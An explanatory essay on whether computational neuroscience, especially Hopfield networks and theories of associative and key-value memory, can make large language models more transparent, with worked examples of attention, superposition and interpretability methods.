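# Whether computational neuroscience can make large language models more transparent in how they generate outputs

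## How a language model produces its output, and what it would take to make that transparent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. A chat program repeatedly runs the model, picks one of these words or fragments, and appends it to the text. Engineers choose the network's layout and training objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. Nobody assigns those numbers a meaning, so the developers can record every step of arithmetic behind an answer and still be unable to explain why the model gave that answer.

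Computational neuroscience builds mathematical models of nervous systems, such as models of how networks of neurons store a memory, retrieve it from a partial cue and change with experience. Some researchers think its theories or methods could make language models more transparent. Judging that idea requires understanding something about what happens inside a language model and defining "transparent" strictly enough that an explanation could fail to qualify.

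### One prompt, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The France prompt consists of common words, and GPT-2, an early open model, splits it into five tokens, one per word.

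For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned in training. At this stage the vector for "France" reflects only the word and, in some models, its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

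h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update,

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the layers only ever add to it, one can later take the final vector apart and measure what each component put in.

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. As *DePass* (2025) sets out, the layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, "is", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token so far, including its own, and rescales the results into scores. The softmax function turns the scores s into weights that add up to one:

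weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i).

The output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by those weights. Suppose "France" scores 4, "capital" scores 1 and the other three tokens score 0. Then "France" receives a weight of about 0.91, "capital" about 0.05 and the others under 0.02 each, so the output at the last position is mostly the value vector of "France". Each of these operations is called an attention head, and a layer runs several in parallel, each with its own matrices.

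Next, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one large matrix, applies a non-linear function that suppresses most of the weak results, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the update. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. "Paris" should be among the most probable tokens.

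*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces prompts of this kind through GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads. The paper puts 15 countries into 15 phrasings and converts the residual stream at the last position into word probabilities after every layer. The country's name began to stand out at layer 9 (counting from zero), and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two heads were mainly responsible for copying the country's name to the last position. Both had most of their attention weight on the name, and the larger that weight, the more strongly they wrote the name into the last position (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). A late MLP layer then added a component pointing towards the capital. The paper compares the process to a function, get_capital(X), with the heads supplying the argument X.

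That account is roughly right, but the same experiments complicate it. One of the two heads converts some countries into their capitals on its own, before any late MLP layer has acted. In every model the team examined, the final layer also suppresses the correct answer. Lv and colleagues suspect that this suppression guards against confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily.

### Weights and context

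The prompt contains "France" but not "Paris", so the link between them must come from the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. The last position gets information from the prompt through the keys and values of the earlier tokens, which the software caches while it generates text. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "parametric memory" for what the weights hold and "contextual memory" for the activations and caches that form during a run. Another survey, *AI Meets Brain* (2025), compares both to human memory systems, with the context corresponding to working memory.

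*Learning to Remember* (2026) reports that a cache usually lasts no longer than a session, whereas a change to the weights persists and alters later behaviour. Memory in the weights is also often less transparent and harder to edit safely. A person can read a fact about France in the prompt but can't find it as a line of text in the weights.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested how models answer when the prompt contradicts a fact memorised in training. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They ran nearly 63,000 pairings of a country and a false capital through Pythia, a family of open research models with public training text. The models returned the memorised answer more often when the country was common in that text, and gave the false city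 less often when the city was common. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the memorised answer more often.

The team then searched the 384 attention heads of one Pythia model for those that favoured one answer or the other. When they multiplied the value vectors of a single "memory head" by a negative number, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%. Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was harder, so the head is not a simple switch between the prompt and memorised facts.

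A model can use the same information differently depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the weights. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, invented words, defined them through 50 examples, and supplied the examples either as context or through a short burst of extra training just before the question. All four small models they tested recalled the facts perfectly from context, but recall from the weights never rose above 5%, and on one model even 200 training steps did not help. On a harder task, in which the model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract accordingly, supplying the examples both ways worked better than either way alone. MLP neurons associated with the comparison were more active when the examples were in context, and those associated with the arithmetic were more active when the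 examples were in the weights. The recall figures do not carry over to ordinary facts, such as those about Paris, because a model learns these through much longer training than a burst of 2 to 200 steps. But the neuron measurements suggest that an explanation that works for information in the prompt may not work for the same information in the weights.

### Why the internals are hard to read

A person could list every multiplication a transformer performs between "The capital of France is" and "Paris", so in one sense nothing in it is hidden. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this "straightforward explanation" and grants that it is complete, accurate and open to refutation. But such an explanation treats every input as a separate case, and it is neither concise nor illuminating. People who ask why a model said something want an explanation that uses concepts and is short enough to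 follow.

Interpretability research studies a trained network's internals to explain its behaviour. Early attempts to find concepts in single neurons, meaning single coordinates of a layer's activations, ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that neuroscientists had found the same in brains. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human neuron that became famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston but also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

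One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The network represents a mixture by adding the vectors in proportion to the amount of each colour. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, because the first is positive for red and negative for green and blue, while the second is zero for red, positive for green and negative for blue.

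The colours can still be partly recovered by taking the dot product of the mixture with each arrow and discarding negative results. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for the others, so only red remains. Red and green together give 1/2 each and −1 for blue, which is the right pair at half strength. The scheme breaks when all three colours are present, because different mixtures can land on the same point. Dark red, with red at one third strength and no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0), and so does salmon pink, with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds. White, with all three at full strength, cancels to (0, 0), the same as black. These collisions cannot happen if no mixture contains more than two of the colours.

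Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks trained on artificial data and found that packing in more features than dimensions depended on how rarely each feature occurred. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved limits for an idealised version with on-off features. With d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, a simple readout identifies the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is at most on the order of d/log n. If the readout must work for every possible combination, the guarantee for the best-spread directions drops to about √d, or about a hundred features for ten thousand neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may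 need cleaner, dedicated directions.

How well this describes real language models is less certain. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and they leave open whether superposition is fundamentally true of networks or just a useful way to think about them. It has shaped the field's tools all the same. Four of them come up repeatedly:

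- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, to see whether some piece of information (say, whether a statement is true) can be read from them.
- Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run, for example from a prompt about Poland, to see whether the output changes.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature is monosemantic, responding to one recognisable concept only.
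- An attribution graph maps how such features feed into one another on a single prompt, as when, in an example that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first reaches Texas and then Austin.

### Three tests of transparency

Transparency here means having an account of why a model gave an output, one that a person can follow and that passes three tests. The full list of the model's multiplications would pass all three tests, but it would not make the model transparent because a person could not follow it.

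**Prediction.** One test of an account of a model is whether it predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to reach some other practical goal. Predicting that the model will answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland is weak evidence for an account, because anyone who knows the capital could make that prediction. Correctly predicting something that rival accounts would not, such as a particular error, is stronger evidence. An account can also pass this test without examining the model's internals. Yu and colleagues could predict from word counts alone which false capitals a model was more likely to accept, which is useful but does not explain the mechanism.

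One can test an account of how a model produces an output by intervening on the part it names and checking whether the output changes as the account implies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, which identify what one would have to alter to get a different result. Lv and colleagues replaced the output of individual attention heads with an average taken from prompts about other countries, and the score of the correct capital fell most when they replaced either of the two heads in their account.

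A fall in the score shows that a part matters, but it is fairly weak evidence of what the part does, because several accounts may predict the same fall. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. They also warn against concluding that a network uses information just because the information is present in it. An account is stronger when it specifies in advance which quantity should change, in which direction, and what should stay the same.

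Networks can also compensate for disabled components, which masks the damage. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found attention heads that copy the right name into the output. When they disabled those heads, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so. An experimenter who looked only at the final output could conclude that the disabled heads were unimportant.

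**Coverage** is how much of the model's behaviour an account explains. An explanation covers very little if it holds only for the examples researchers used to find it. Wang and colleagues proposed three narrower criteria for a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out one task. The circuit alone should do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). Their own circuit of 26 heads improved on a naive alternative but failed the most demanding of these checks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria and adds a check on prompts that were not used to choose the circuit. Its largest circuit, with 189 heads, did better alone than the whole model did, presumably because some of the removed components were working against the correct answer.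 This makes the circuit an imperfect stand-in for the model.

These criteria all concern a single task, so a circuit could meet every one while accounting for a tiny part of what the model does. The France account is an example. Lv and colleagues checked it on several models, up to a version of Llama-2 with seven billion parameters, but on only two kinds of fact, capitals and the developers of products. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Existing explanations seem further from passing the coverage test than the other two.

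### What neuroscience might contribute

Neuroscientists have worked on a comparable problem for much longer, with less access to the system they study. David Marr, a founder of computational neuroscience, argued that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of description: what problem it solves, by what procedure, and in what physical material. Keller and Eisenmann observe that for a language model we know the material perfectly and tend to assume that we know the problem, since engineers wrote the training objective. We lack a description of the procedure, and computational neuroscience specialises in proposing procedures. In predictive coding, a well-known example, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, which send back the errors. The errors quickly correct the brain's current estimate of its surroundings and slowly adjust the connections,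 so the same signal serves perception and learning. Theories of memory similarly specify what a network stores, what serves as the cue and when retrieval should fail.

The claim that all this could make language models more transparent has no standard version, and people who make it can mean three different things.

Some people think theories of the brain already describe existing language models. Attention compares a query with keys and returns values, which closely resembles retrieving a memory from a cue. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that MLP layers too are "widely hypothesized" to work as key-value memories. If the resemblance is more than verbal, a theory of memory should predict what a trained model will retrieve, confuse and lose. But theories of the brain are themselves unfinished. Sharkey and colleagues remark that even if language models wrote by the same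 processes as people, this would explain little, because nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write either.

Others mean that we should build models more like brains, because such models would be easier to interpret. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) argues for adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory (memory of particular events) to today's architectures, and lists interpretability among the benefits. Foresight Institute, which warns of AI becoming a black box "with alien reasoning", invites proposals for biologically inspired architectures through its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, though it is shifting the programme's focus. Even if such proposals succeeded completely, the models now in use would remain as opaque as before. They also need to show why brain-like networks would be easier to interpret, since brains are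 themselves hard to interpret.

The most modest version is that interpretability researchers can use neuroscience's methods and standards of evidence. Hu and colleagues take this position, arguing that neuroscientists spent decades learning what they can and cannot conclude from a selective neuron or a lesion, and that interpretability researchers are encountering the same pitfalls. Some of the methods are already in use. Keller and Eisenmann describe linear probes as essentially equivalent to a technique for decoding brain scans, except that a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, while every activation in a language model can be read exactly. This version does not require brains and transformers to work alike, so it would hold even if every theory of biological memory proved useless for predicting what a language model does. For the same reason, evidence for it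 does not support the other two versions.

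## The view that theories of memory already describe how language models retrieve

An associative memory is a system that retrieves a stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue, as when a few notes bring back a tune. Researchers have modelled such systems mathematically since at least the 1960s. Their theory covers how many patterns a network can hold, how the patterns interfere, and when the network recalls a pattern that was never stored. Some researchers argue that a transformer's attention is an associative memory in the mathematical sense. If so, the theory should apply to today's language models without changes to their design.

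Proponents derive the attention mechanism in language models from a network that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. They change how sharply the network favours the best match and replace its on-off neurons with continuous numbers.

### Hopfield's network

Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, sets out how the 1982 network works. It has N neurons, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1). One stores a set of patterns by giving the connection between neurons i and j the strength

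J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i(μ) ξ_j(μ),

where ξ_i(μ) is the state of neuron i in pattern μ. The strength goes up for every pattern in which the two neurons agree and down for every pattern in which they differ. This is a form of Hebbian learning, the strengthening of a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. Each connection sums contributions from all the patterns, so no single connection holds a readable copy of any of them.

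To recall a pattern, the network starts in the state given by the cue. The neurons then update one at a time. Each adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the strengths of their connections to it, and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. Suppose four neurons store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), so that every connection is +1/4 or −1/4, and the cue is (+1, +1, −1, +1), with the last neuron wrong. The last neuron receives −1/4 from each of the other three, for a total of −3/4, and switches to −1. The other neurons' totals match the signs of their current states, so they don't change, and the network has recovered the pattern.

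Hopfield showed that this process always comes to rest. He assigned each state of the network an energy,

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} J_ij s_i s_j,

where s_i is the present state of neuron i. In the four-neuron example the energy is 0 at the cue and −1.5 at the stored pattern. Every switch lowers E, and there are only finitely many states, so the switching must stop. People often picture the energy as a landscape in which each memory is the bottom of a valley and a cue is a starting point on the slope. The proof needs connections that are equally strong in both directions and neurons that update one at a time. It guarantees that the network stops somewhere, which may not be at the right memory.

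Retrieval errors come from crosstalk between stored patterns. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct state with a strength of 1, while the other patterns act as roughly random noise. With p random patterns stored in N neurons, the noise has a variance of about p/N. By this estimate, storing 138 patterns in 1,000 neurons would put only about 0.4% of the neurons in the wrong state. But each wrong neuron adds to the noise that the others receive. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later accounted for this feedback and found that retrieval breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Dehghani points out that this figure is specific to very large networks that store random, unrelated patterns by the Hebbian rule. Other learning rules can reach one pattern per neuron.

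The network can also recall patterns that nobody stored. Setting each neuron to the state that at least two of three stored patterns share produces a mixture that overlaps each original by one half. Its energy is about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a true memory, so its valley is shallower, but the network can still get stuck there. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* compares this behaviour to hallucination in neural networks. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since a mixture state arises when real memories interfere, whereas a language model may also state a falsehood because it never learned the fact.

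### From Hopfield's network to attention

A Hopfield network limited to 0.138 patterns per neuron would be a poor model of anything that has to pick one item out of thousands. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the limit to the shape of the energy function. Up to a constant factor, Hopfield's energy can be written as the sum of each memory's squared overlap with the present state. Squaring does not separate a good match from a mediocre one very well. If a cue overlaps the right memory by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.6, the squares are 0.81 and 0.36, so the wrong memory still contributes nearly half as much as the right one.

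Their dense associative memory raises the overlap to a higher power n. At n = 10 the better match in this example contributes about 58 times as much as the other. The number of patterns that the network can recall without any error becomes roughly

K ≈ N^(n−1) / (2 (2n−3)!! ln N),

where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n−3. For 1,000 neurons the formula gives about 72 patterns at n = 2, which is Hopfield's network under a stricter standard than the one behind 0.138. At n = 3 it gives about 24,000.

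The power also changes what a single memory contains. Krotov and Hopfield trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits. At low powers, each learned memory was a feature, a fragment that many digits shared, and the network recognised a digit by combining several of them. At high powers, each memory was a prototype that resembled a whole digit. This matters for transparency because one can trace an answer to a single memory only when the match is sharp enough for that memory to dominate.

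Mete Demircigil and co-workers went further in 2017 and replaced the power with an exponential, which raised the capacity for on-off patterns to about 2^(N/2). At that load, however, the valleys shrink to nothing, so the network can hold a pattern but cannot recover it from a damaged cue. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, then adapted the exponential version to states and patterns made of continuous numbers. Leaving out constants, their energy is

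E = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i · state) + ½ |state|².

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the stored patterns, and the number β sets how sharply the network favours the best match. The first term is low when the state lies close to some stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. Moving one full step down the slope of this energy gives the update

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ state),

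where X is the matrix with the stored patterns as its columns. Xᵀ state is the list of dot products between the state and each pattern, the softmax turns them into weights, and multiplying by X takes the weighted average of the patterns.

Attention performs the same operations. Ramsauer and colleagues derive the standard attention formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. They treat the state as a query and the stored patterns as keys, set β to 1/√d, where d is the length of a query, and multiply the result by one more matrix to turn keys into values.

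They also proved the capacity result behind the claim that attention can hold "exponentially many" patterns. The theorem concerns random patterns of equal length. With β = 1, patterns of length 3√(d−1) and a one in a thousand chance of failure, it guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions but about 1.7 million in 64, the number of dimensions in a GPT-2 small query. These figures describe how many vectors the network can tell apart. They do not mean that the memory is compact, since a transformer keeps a separate key for every token. The theorem also doesn't cover patterns that resemble each other, as the keys of related words may well do.

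### Clean retrieval and blending

Suppose a prompt says that Anna lives in Lyon, Anne lives in Nice and Boris lives in Oslo, and then asks where Anna lives. If an attention head's query has similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the keys of the three entries, its attention weights are proportional to exp(0.9β), exp(0.6β) and exp(0.1β).

At β = 10 the weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003. The head returns almost exactly the value stored for Anna, and the model answers "Lyon" unless something later in the model interferes. The explanation for this output is simple and easy to test. The answer came from Anna's entry in the prompt, so replacing "Lyon" with "Lille" in that entry should change it, and changing Boris's city should have no effect.

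At β = 1 the weights are about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21, so the head returns a blend in which Lyon has the largest share but less than half. Later layers may still produce "Lyon", but they have to extract it from the mixture, and the model is more likely to give an uncertain or wrong answer. The theory also predicts that Nice will intrude more often than Oslo, because Anne's key is closer to the query. An explanation of a blended output has to mention all three entries, and replacing any one of them won't show where the output came from.

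The network that Ramsauer and colleagues describe can settle close to a single pattern, on an average of a few similar patterns, or on an average of all the stored patterns. Which state it reaches depends on β and on how far each pattern is separated from the rest, measured as the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. A transformer can move between these cases without changing β. Only the product of β and the similarity enters the softmax, so training can make retrieval sharper by lengthening the queries and keys.

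People who hold this view think these results supply the kind of explanation that interpretability has lacked. The results use measurable similarities and separations to predict which outputs should be reliable and which items the model should confuse. The algebra cannot show whether trained language models behave this way, so the predictions have to be tested.

### Why a memory would separate keys from values

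A Hopfield network takes in a damaged pattern and returns the repaired one, so the cue and the content are the same kind of thing. Attention instead searches by keys and returns values. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue that brains probably do something similar.

Their starting point is a memory model that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972. Each item consists of a key k and a value v, and the memory stores it by adding the product kᵀv to a matrix M. Querying the memory means multiplying a query q by M, which works out as

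retrieved value = Σ_n (q · k_n) v_n.

The memory returns every stored value, weighted by how well its key matches the query. Hopfield's network is the special case in which keys and values are identical. Passing the weights through a softmax, which separates similar memories, gives attention. Other separating functions give dense associative memory and several older models. If queries were never noisy, it would be best to return only the value with the closest key, but then a small disturbance could switch the result from one memory to another. The softmax is one compromise between separating memories and tolerating noise.

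Keys and values are separate representations because they serve different purposes. A value should preserve the content faithfully, while a key only has to be easy to tell from other keys, like an entry in a book's index, which helps a reader find a passage without repeating it. Two events with nearly identical content should therefore have similar values but very different keys. A memory that uses one representation for both purposes has to compromise between preserving content and keeping events easy to tell apart.

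Gershman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has two-dimensional keys and values. They assigned each key-value pair to one of two classes and trained the model to output (0, 1) for one class and (1, 0) for the other. The values moved towards those two targets. The keys started out mixed together and, although they had no targets of their own, moved into opposite quadrants, where the softmax could easily separate them.

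One proposal is that the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is important for remembering particular events, and the idea that it indexes memories stored elsewhere is several decades old. The evidence cited for the proposal includes a study of birds that hide food. Their hippocampal activity differed for each of more than 100 caches, even those at the same location, and the same pattern reappeared when a bird retrieved the food. In another experiment, Gordon Winocur and co-workers gave rats shocks in one cage. A day later the rats froze only in that cage, but after a week they also froze in a different one. A brief return to the first cage led them to distinguish the two again, unless their hippocampus was damaged. On the key-value reading, the reminder supplied a precise query, but the damaged rats no longer had the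 keys to match it.

The account also treats most forgetting as a failure to find a memory that still exists. In experiments by Richard Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and then tried to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of that earlier list and not on the length of the latest one, which suggests that new words had not pushed old ones out. Gershman and colleagues reproduced something similar in a small image classifier. It learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones with about 99% accuracy, but after training on T-shirts and trousers, its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%.

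A linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as a key-value memory that stores every training input as a key and the resulting error signal as its value. When a classifier stopped recognising digits, the traces of those digits were therefore still present in its weights. Researchers multiplied the traces by a number greater than one, and the classifier recognised digits again without retraining. To do this, they used a record of every training step that showed which steps involved digits. An equivalent record for a large language model would be enormous, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of how outputs could be explained through training traces than as a practical method for doing so.

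People can often tell that they know a name before they can produce it. Gershman and colleagues take this as a sign that a query can match a key without retrieving the value, and they propose that people can use keys to find memories but cannot recall the keys themselves. Attention is closely analogous, because its keys affect the weights but never enter the output average. A head's output therefore does not show why the head chose a particular token, and finding out requires examining the queries and keys.

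The paper calls the connections it draws "speculative". One of its predictions, that the hippocampus should be able to undo the exaggerated differences it creates between similar memories, had not been tested when the paper appeared. There are also several theories of memory, so anyone who says that the theory of memory describes language models has to specify which one they mean. In many models, retrieval collapses once the number of stored items passes a threshold, whereas models that use fixed, well-spaced keys get worse only gradually, as people do.

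### The hippocampal reading of transformers

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) made the most specific link to the brain in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. They started from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that learns to predict what an animal will see next as it moves around. If the animal sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west, the model should predict the cat, even if the animal has never gone west from the pig before. To do so, the model has to learn that the four moves cancel out.

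The model keeps a running estimate of its location, which it updates with every move. At each step it combines the location with what it sees into a single vector p and stores p by Hebbian learning in fast weights, connections that change while the network processes its input. To predict, it works out the next location and uses that as a cue. One step of retrieval, without the model's non-linear function, gives

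retrieved memory = Σ_t (query · p_t) p_t.

This is attention without the softmax, and the estimate of location acts as the transformer's position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence.

Whittington and colleagues then built the corresponding transformer. Its queries and keys come from position alone, its values come from what the animal sees, and it learns how each move changes the position encoding. After the network was trained on many environments, some of its learned position signals resembled grid cells, entorhinal neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations. The units that compute the softmax weights resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire in one location, and like many place cells they changed their preferred locations unpredictably in a new environment.

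Whittington and colleagues explicitly base their argument on the mathematics rather than on the similar firing patterns. That seems right, because two systems can learn similar representations of space by different means. However, the mathematical link is between a modified transformer and a simplified form of one model of the hippocampus. Standard language models don't restrict keys and queries to position, and they don't learn their position signals by tracking movement. Whittington and colleagues also note that people with severe hippocampal damage can speak and understand language well, so a hippocampal account of attention can't simply be an account of how brains handle language. They suggest that neurons in the cortex might do the same job over short periods, and that grammar might provide the "positions", but they tested neither idea.

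Later writers tend to make the weaker claim that transformers resemble the hippocampus in function, not anatomy. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws this analogy because both bind elements together and retrieve context from partial cues. The weaker claim may be enough for explaining a language model's outputs, because equations for capacity and interference hold for any system that satisfies their assumptions, whether or not it resembles a brain.

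The objection that neurons could not compute attention is therefore less serious than it sounds, but supporters of the view have tried to answer it. The difficulty is that, in the softmax, each unit needs the sum over all the other units to compute its own weight, and a neuron cannot get that sum from its own connections. Gershman and colleagues describe a proposal by Leo Kozachkov and co-workers in which astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that surround synapses, perform the missing computation.

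Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, removed the softmax from dense associative memory and had each hidden neuron turn on when its input passes a threshold. Earlier two-layer versions needed one hidden neuron for each stored pattern. In the new network, a memory is a combination of active hidden neurons. If the visible neurons far outnumber the hidden ones, almost every combination is stable, which gives about 2^H memories for H hidden neurons. With 50 hidden neurons, the network stored 60,000 images of handwritten digits as 57,913 distinct resting states. With 500, it stored 50,000 colour photographs as 49,982 distinct states, though the recalled images were approximate.

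This is good evidence that a high-capacity memory does not require implausible neurons. It is weaker evidence that brains use attention, because the result depends on dropping the step that made the update equal to attention. It also complicates the idea of false recall. If almost every combination is stable, nearly all of the network's resting states were never stored. The paper presents this as a strength, since the network also settles on recognisable images when the cue is an image it never stored. But it means that when the network settles on a state, this is no evidence that the state is a memory.

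### Where the identity stops

Ramsauer and colleagues' update is identical to attention only under narrow conditions. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that the two match for a single head whose projections (the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values) leave the vectors unchanged. Real language models differ from this in several ways.

A Hopfield network updates until its state stops changing, while an attention layer updates once. With the earlier similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and three stored patterns of length 1 at right angles to each other, the first update at β = 1 gives weights of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21. A second gives 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, and further updates approach one third each, whatever the cue was. A network that settled would lose all information about the cue, while an attention layer, stopping after one update, still favours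 the right answer. At β = 10, the second update gives the first pattern more than 0.999 of the weight, so settling changes little.

Ramsauer and colleagues reply with a theorem that one update lands very close to the resting state if a pattern is well separated from the others. The bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the product of β and the separation rises by one. Krotov and Hopfield also let their network update only once when it classified digits. The reply succeeds for clean retrieval but is much weaker for blends, which Ramsauer and colleagues report to be common in BERT, an earlier transformer. For a blend, the resting state is where repeated updates would lead, which may be far from what the layer computes. A transformer also adds the result to its existing vector instead of replacing it, so even a perfect retrieval is only one contribution to the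 next state.

The softmax causes a related problem because it never gives any item a weight of exactly zero. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), this makes retrieval only approximate, and it can produce unwanted mixtures of several memories. That paper and *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) describe alternatives that retrieve patterns exactly while keeping the exponential capacity. People who favour the memory view can count this as a success, since researchers used the theory to find a source of error and a way to fix it. But the fix requires changing the model, so it does not make retrieval in existing models more exact.

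Learned projections make it harder to apply Hopfield's theory, in which a cue retrieves the pattern it resembles. In a language model, the word "is" can retrieve information from "France", which it does not resemble, because training has shaped the matrices that turn one into a query and the other into a key. The usual answer is that the projections map both words into a space where they do match, and that the theory applies there. Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, give this answer some support. They proved that, in an idealised task, a shallow transformer with learned softmax attention can learn both to find the relevant document in a mixture and to predict something from its contents. Their proof assumes that the vectors identifying the documents are well separated, which again is the condition for clean retrieval, and that training finds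 the best fit to the data, which real training may not.

Even if the theory applies in the learned space, it doesn't predict which tokens will be close together there, so the capacity formula doesn't explain why "is" attends to "France". Researchers have to measure the queries and keys before they can use the theory to predict how they will compete, and much of the explanation comes from those measurements.

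Attention also can't be read literally as Hopfield's network when its values differ from its keys. Retrieval then outputs a value, which can't in general be fed back in as a query, so there may be no sequence of updates to settle. Gershman and colleagues reply that memory models linking one kind of item to another are at least as old as Hopfield's, and that separating keys from values makes a memory better. This seems a good answer to the objection that attention is not a memory, but it gives up some of the theory. The equations for a single weighted retrieval still hold, while the valleys and resting states need a network whose output can become its next input.

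A language model's answer depends on all of its many attention heads and the MLP layers between them. Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues point to work that treats the attention and MLP computations together as steps towards the minimum of a single energy. If that description held for ordinary language models, the theory would cover the whole forward pass. But such an energy exists only when the weights meet special conditions, which ordinary training does not impose. Hopfield's proof, for example, requires connections to be equal in both directions.

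A more defensible reply is the narrower claim that each attention head performs a retrieval and that the theory describes that step. In the France example, the theory might then explain why the country's name, rather than another word, reached the last position. It would not explain how later MLP layers turn "France" into "Paris", unless those layers are memories too.

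## The view that language models should be built with brain-like memory and learning

The strongest guarantees in the theory of associative memory hold under conditions that ordinary training does not impose. One response is to build new models that meet those conditions from the start, instead of searching for them in existing models. People who favour this think that language models are opaque because of their architecture and how they learn, so a model with more brain-like parts could be designed to be readable.

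Proponents of this view argue that training rewards a transformer only for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. If spreading the concept of currency over hundreds of neurons that also represent other concepts makes predictions slightly better, training will produce that arrangement, which is called superposition. Interpretability researchers then have to separate the mixed concepts. A designer could instead penalize such mixing, or give memory, planning and word choice separate components, so that an investigator would know where to look for each.

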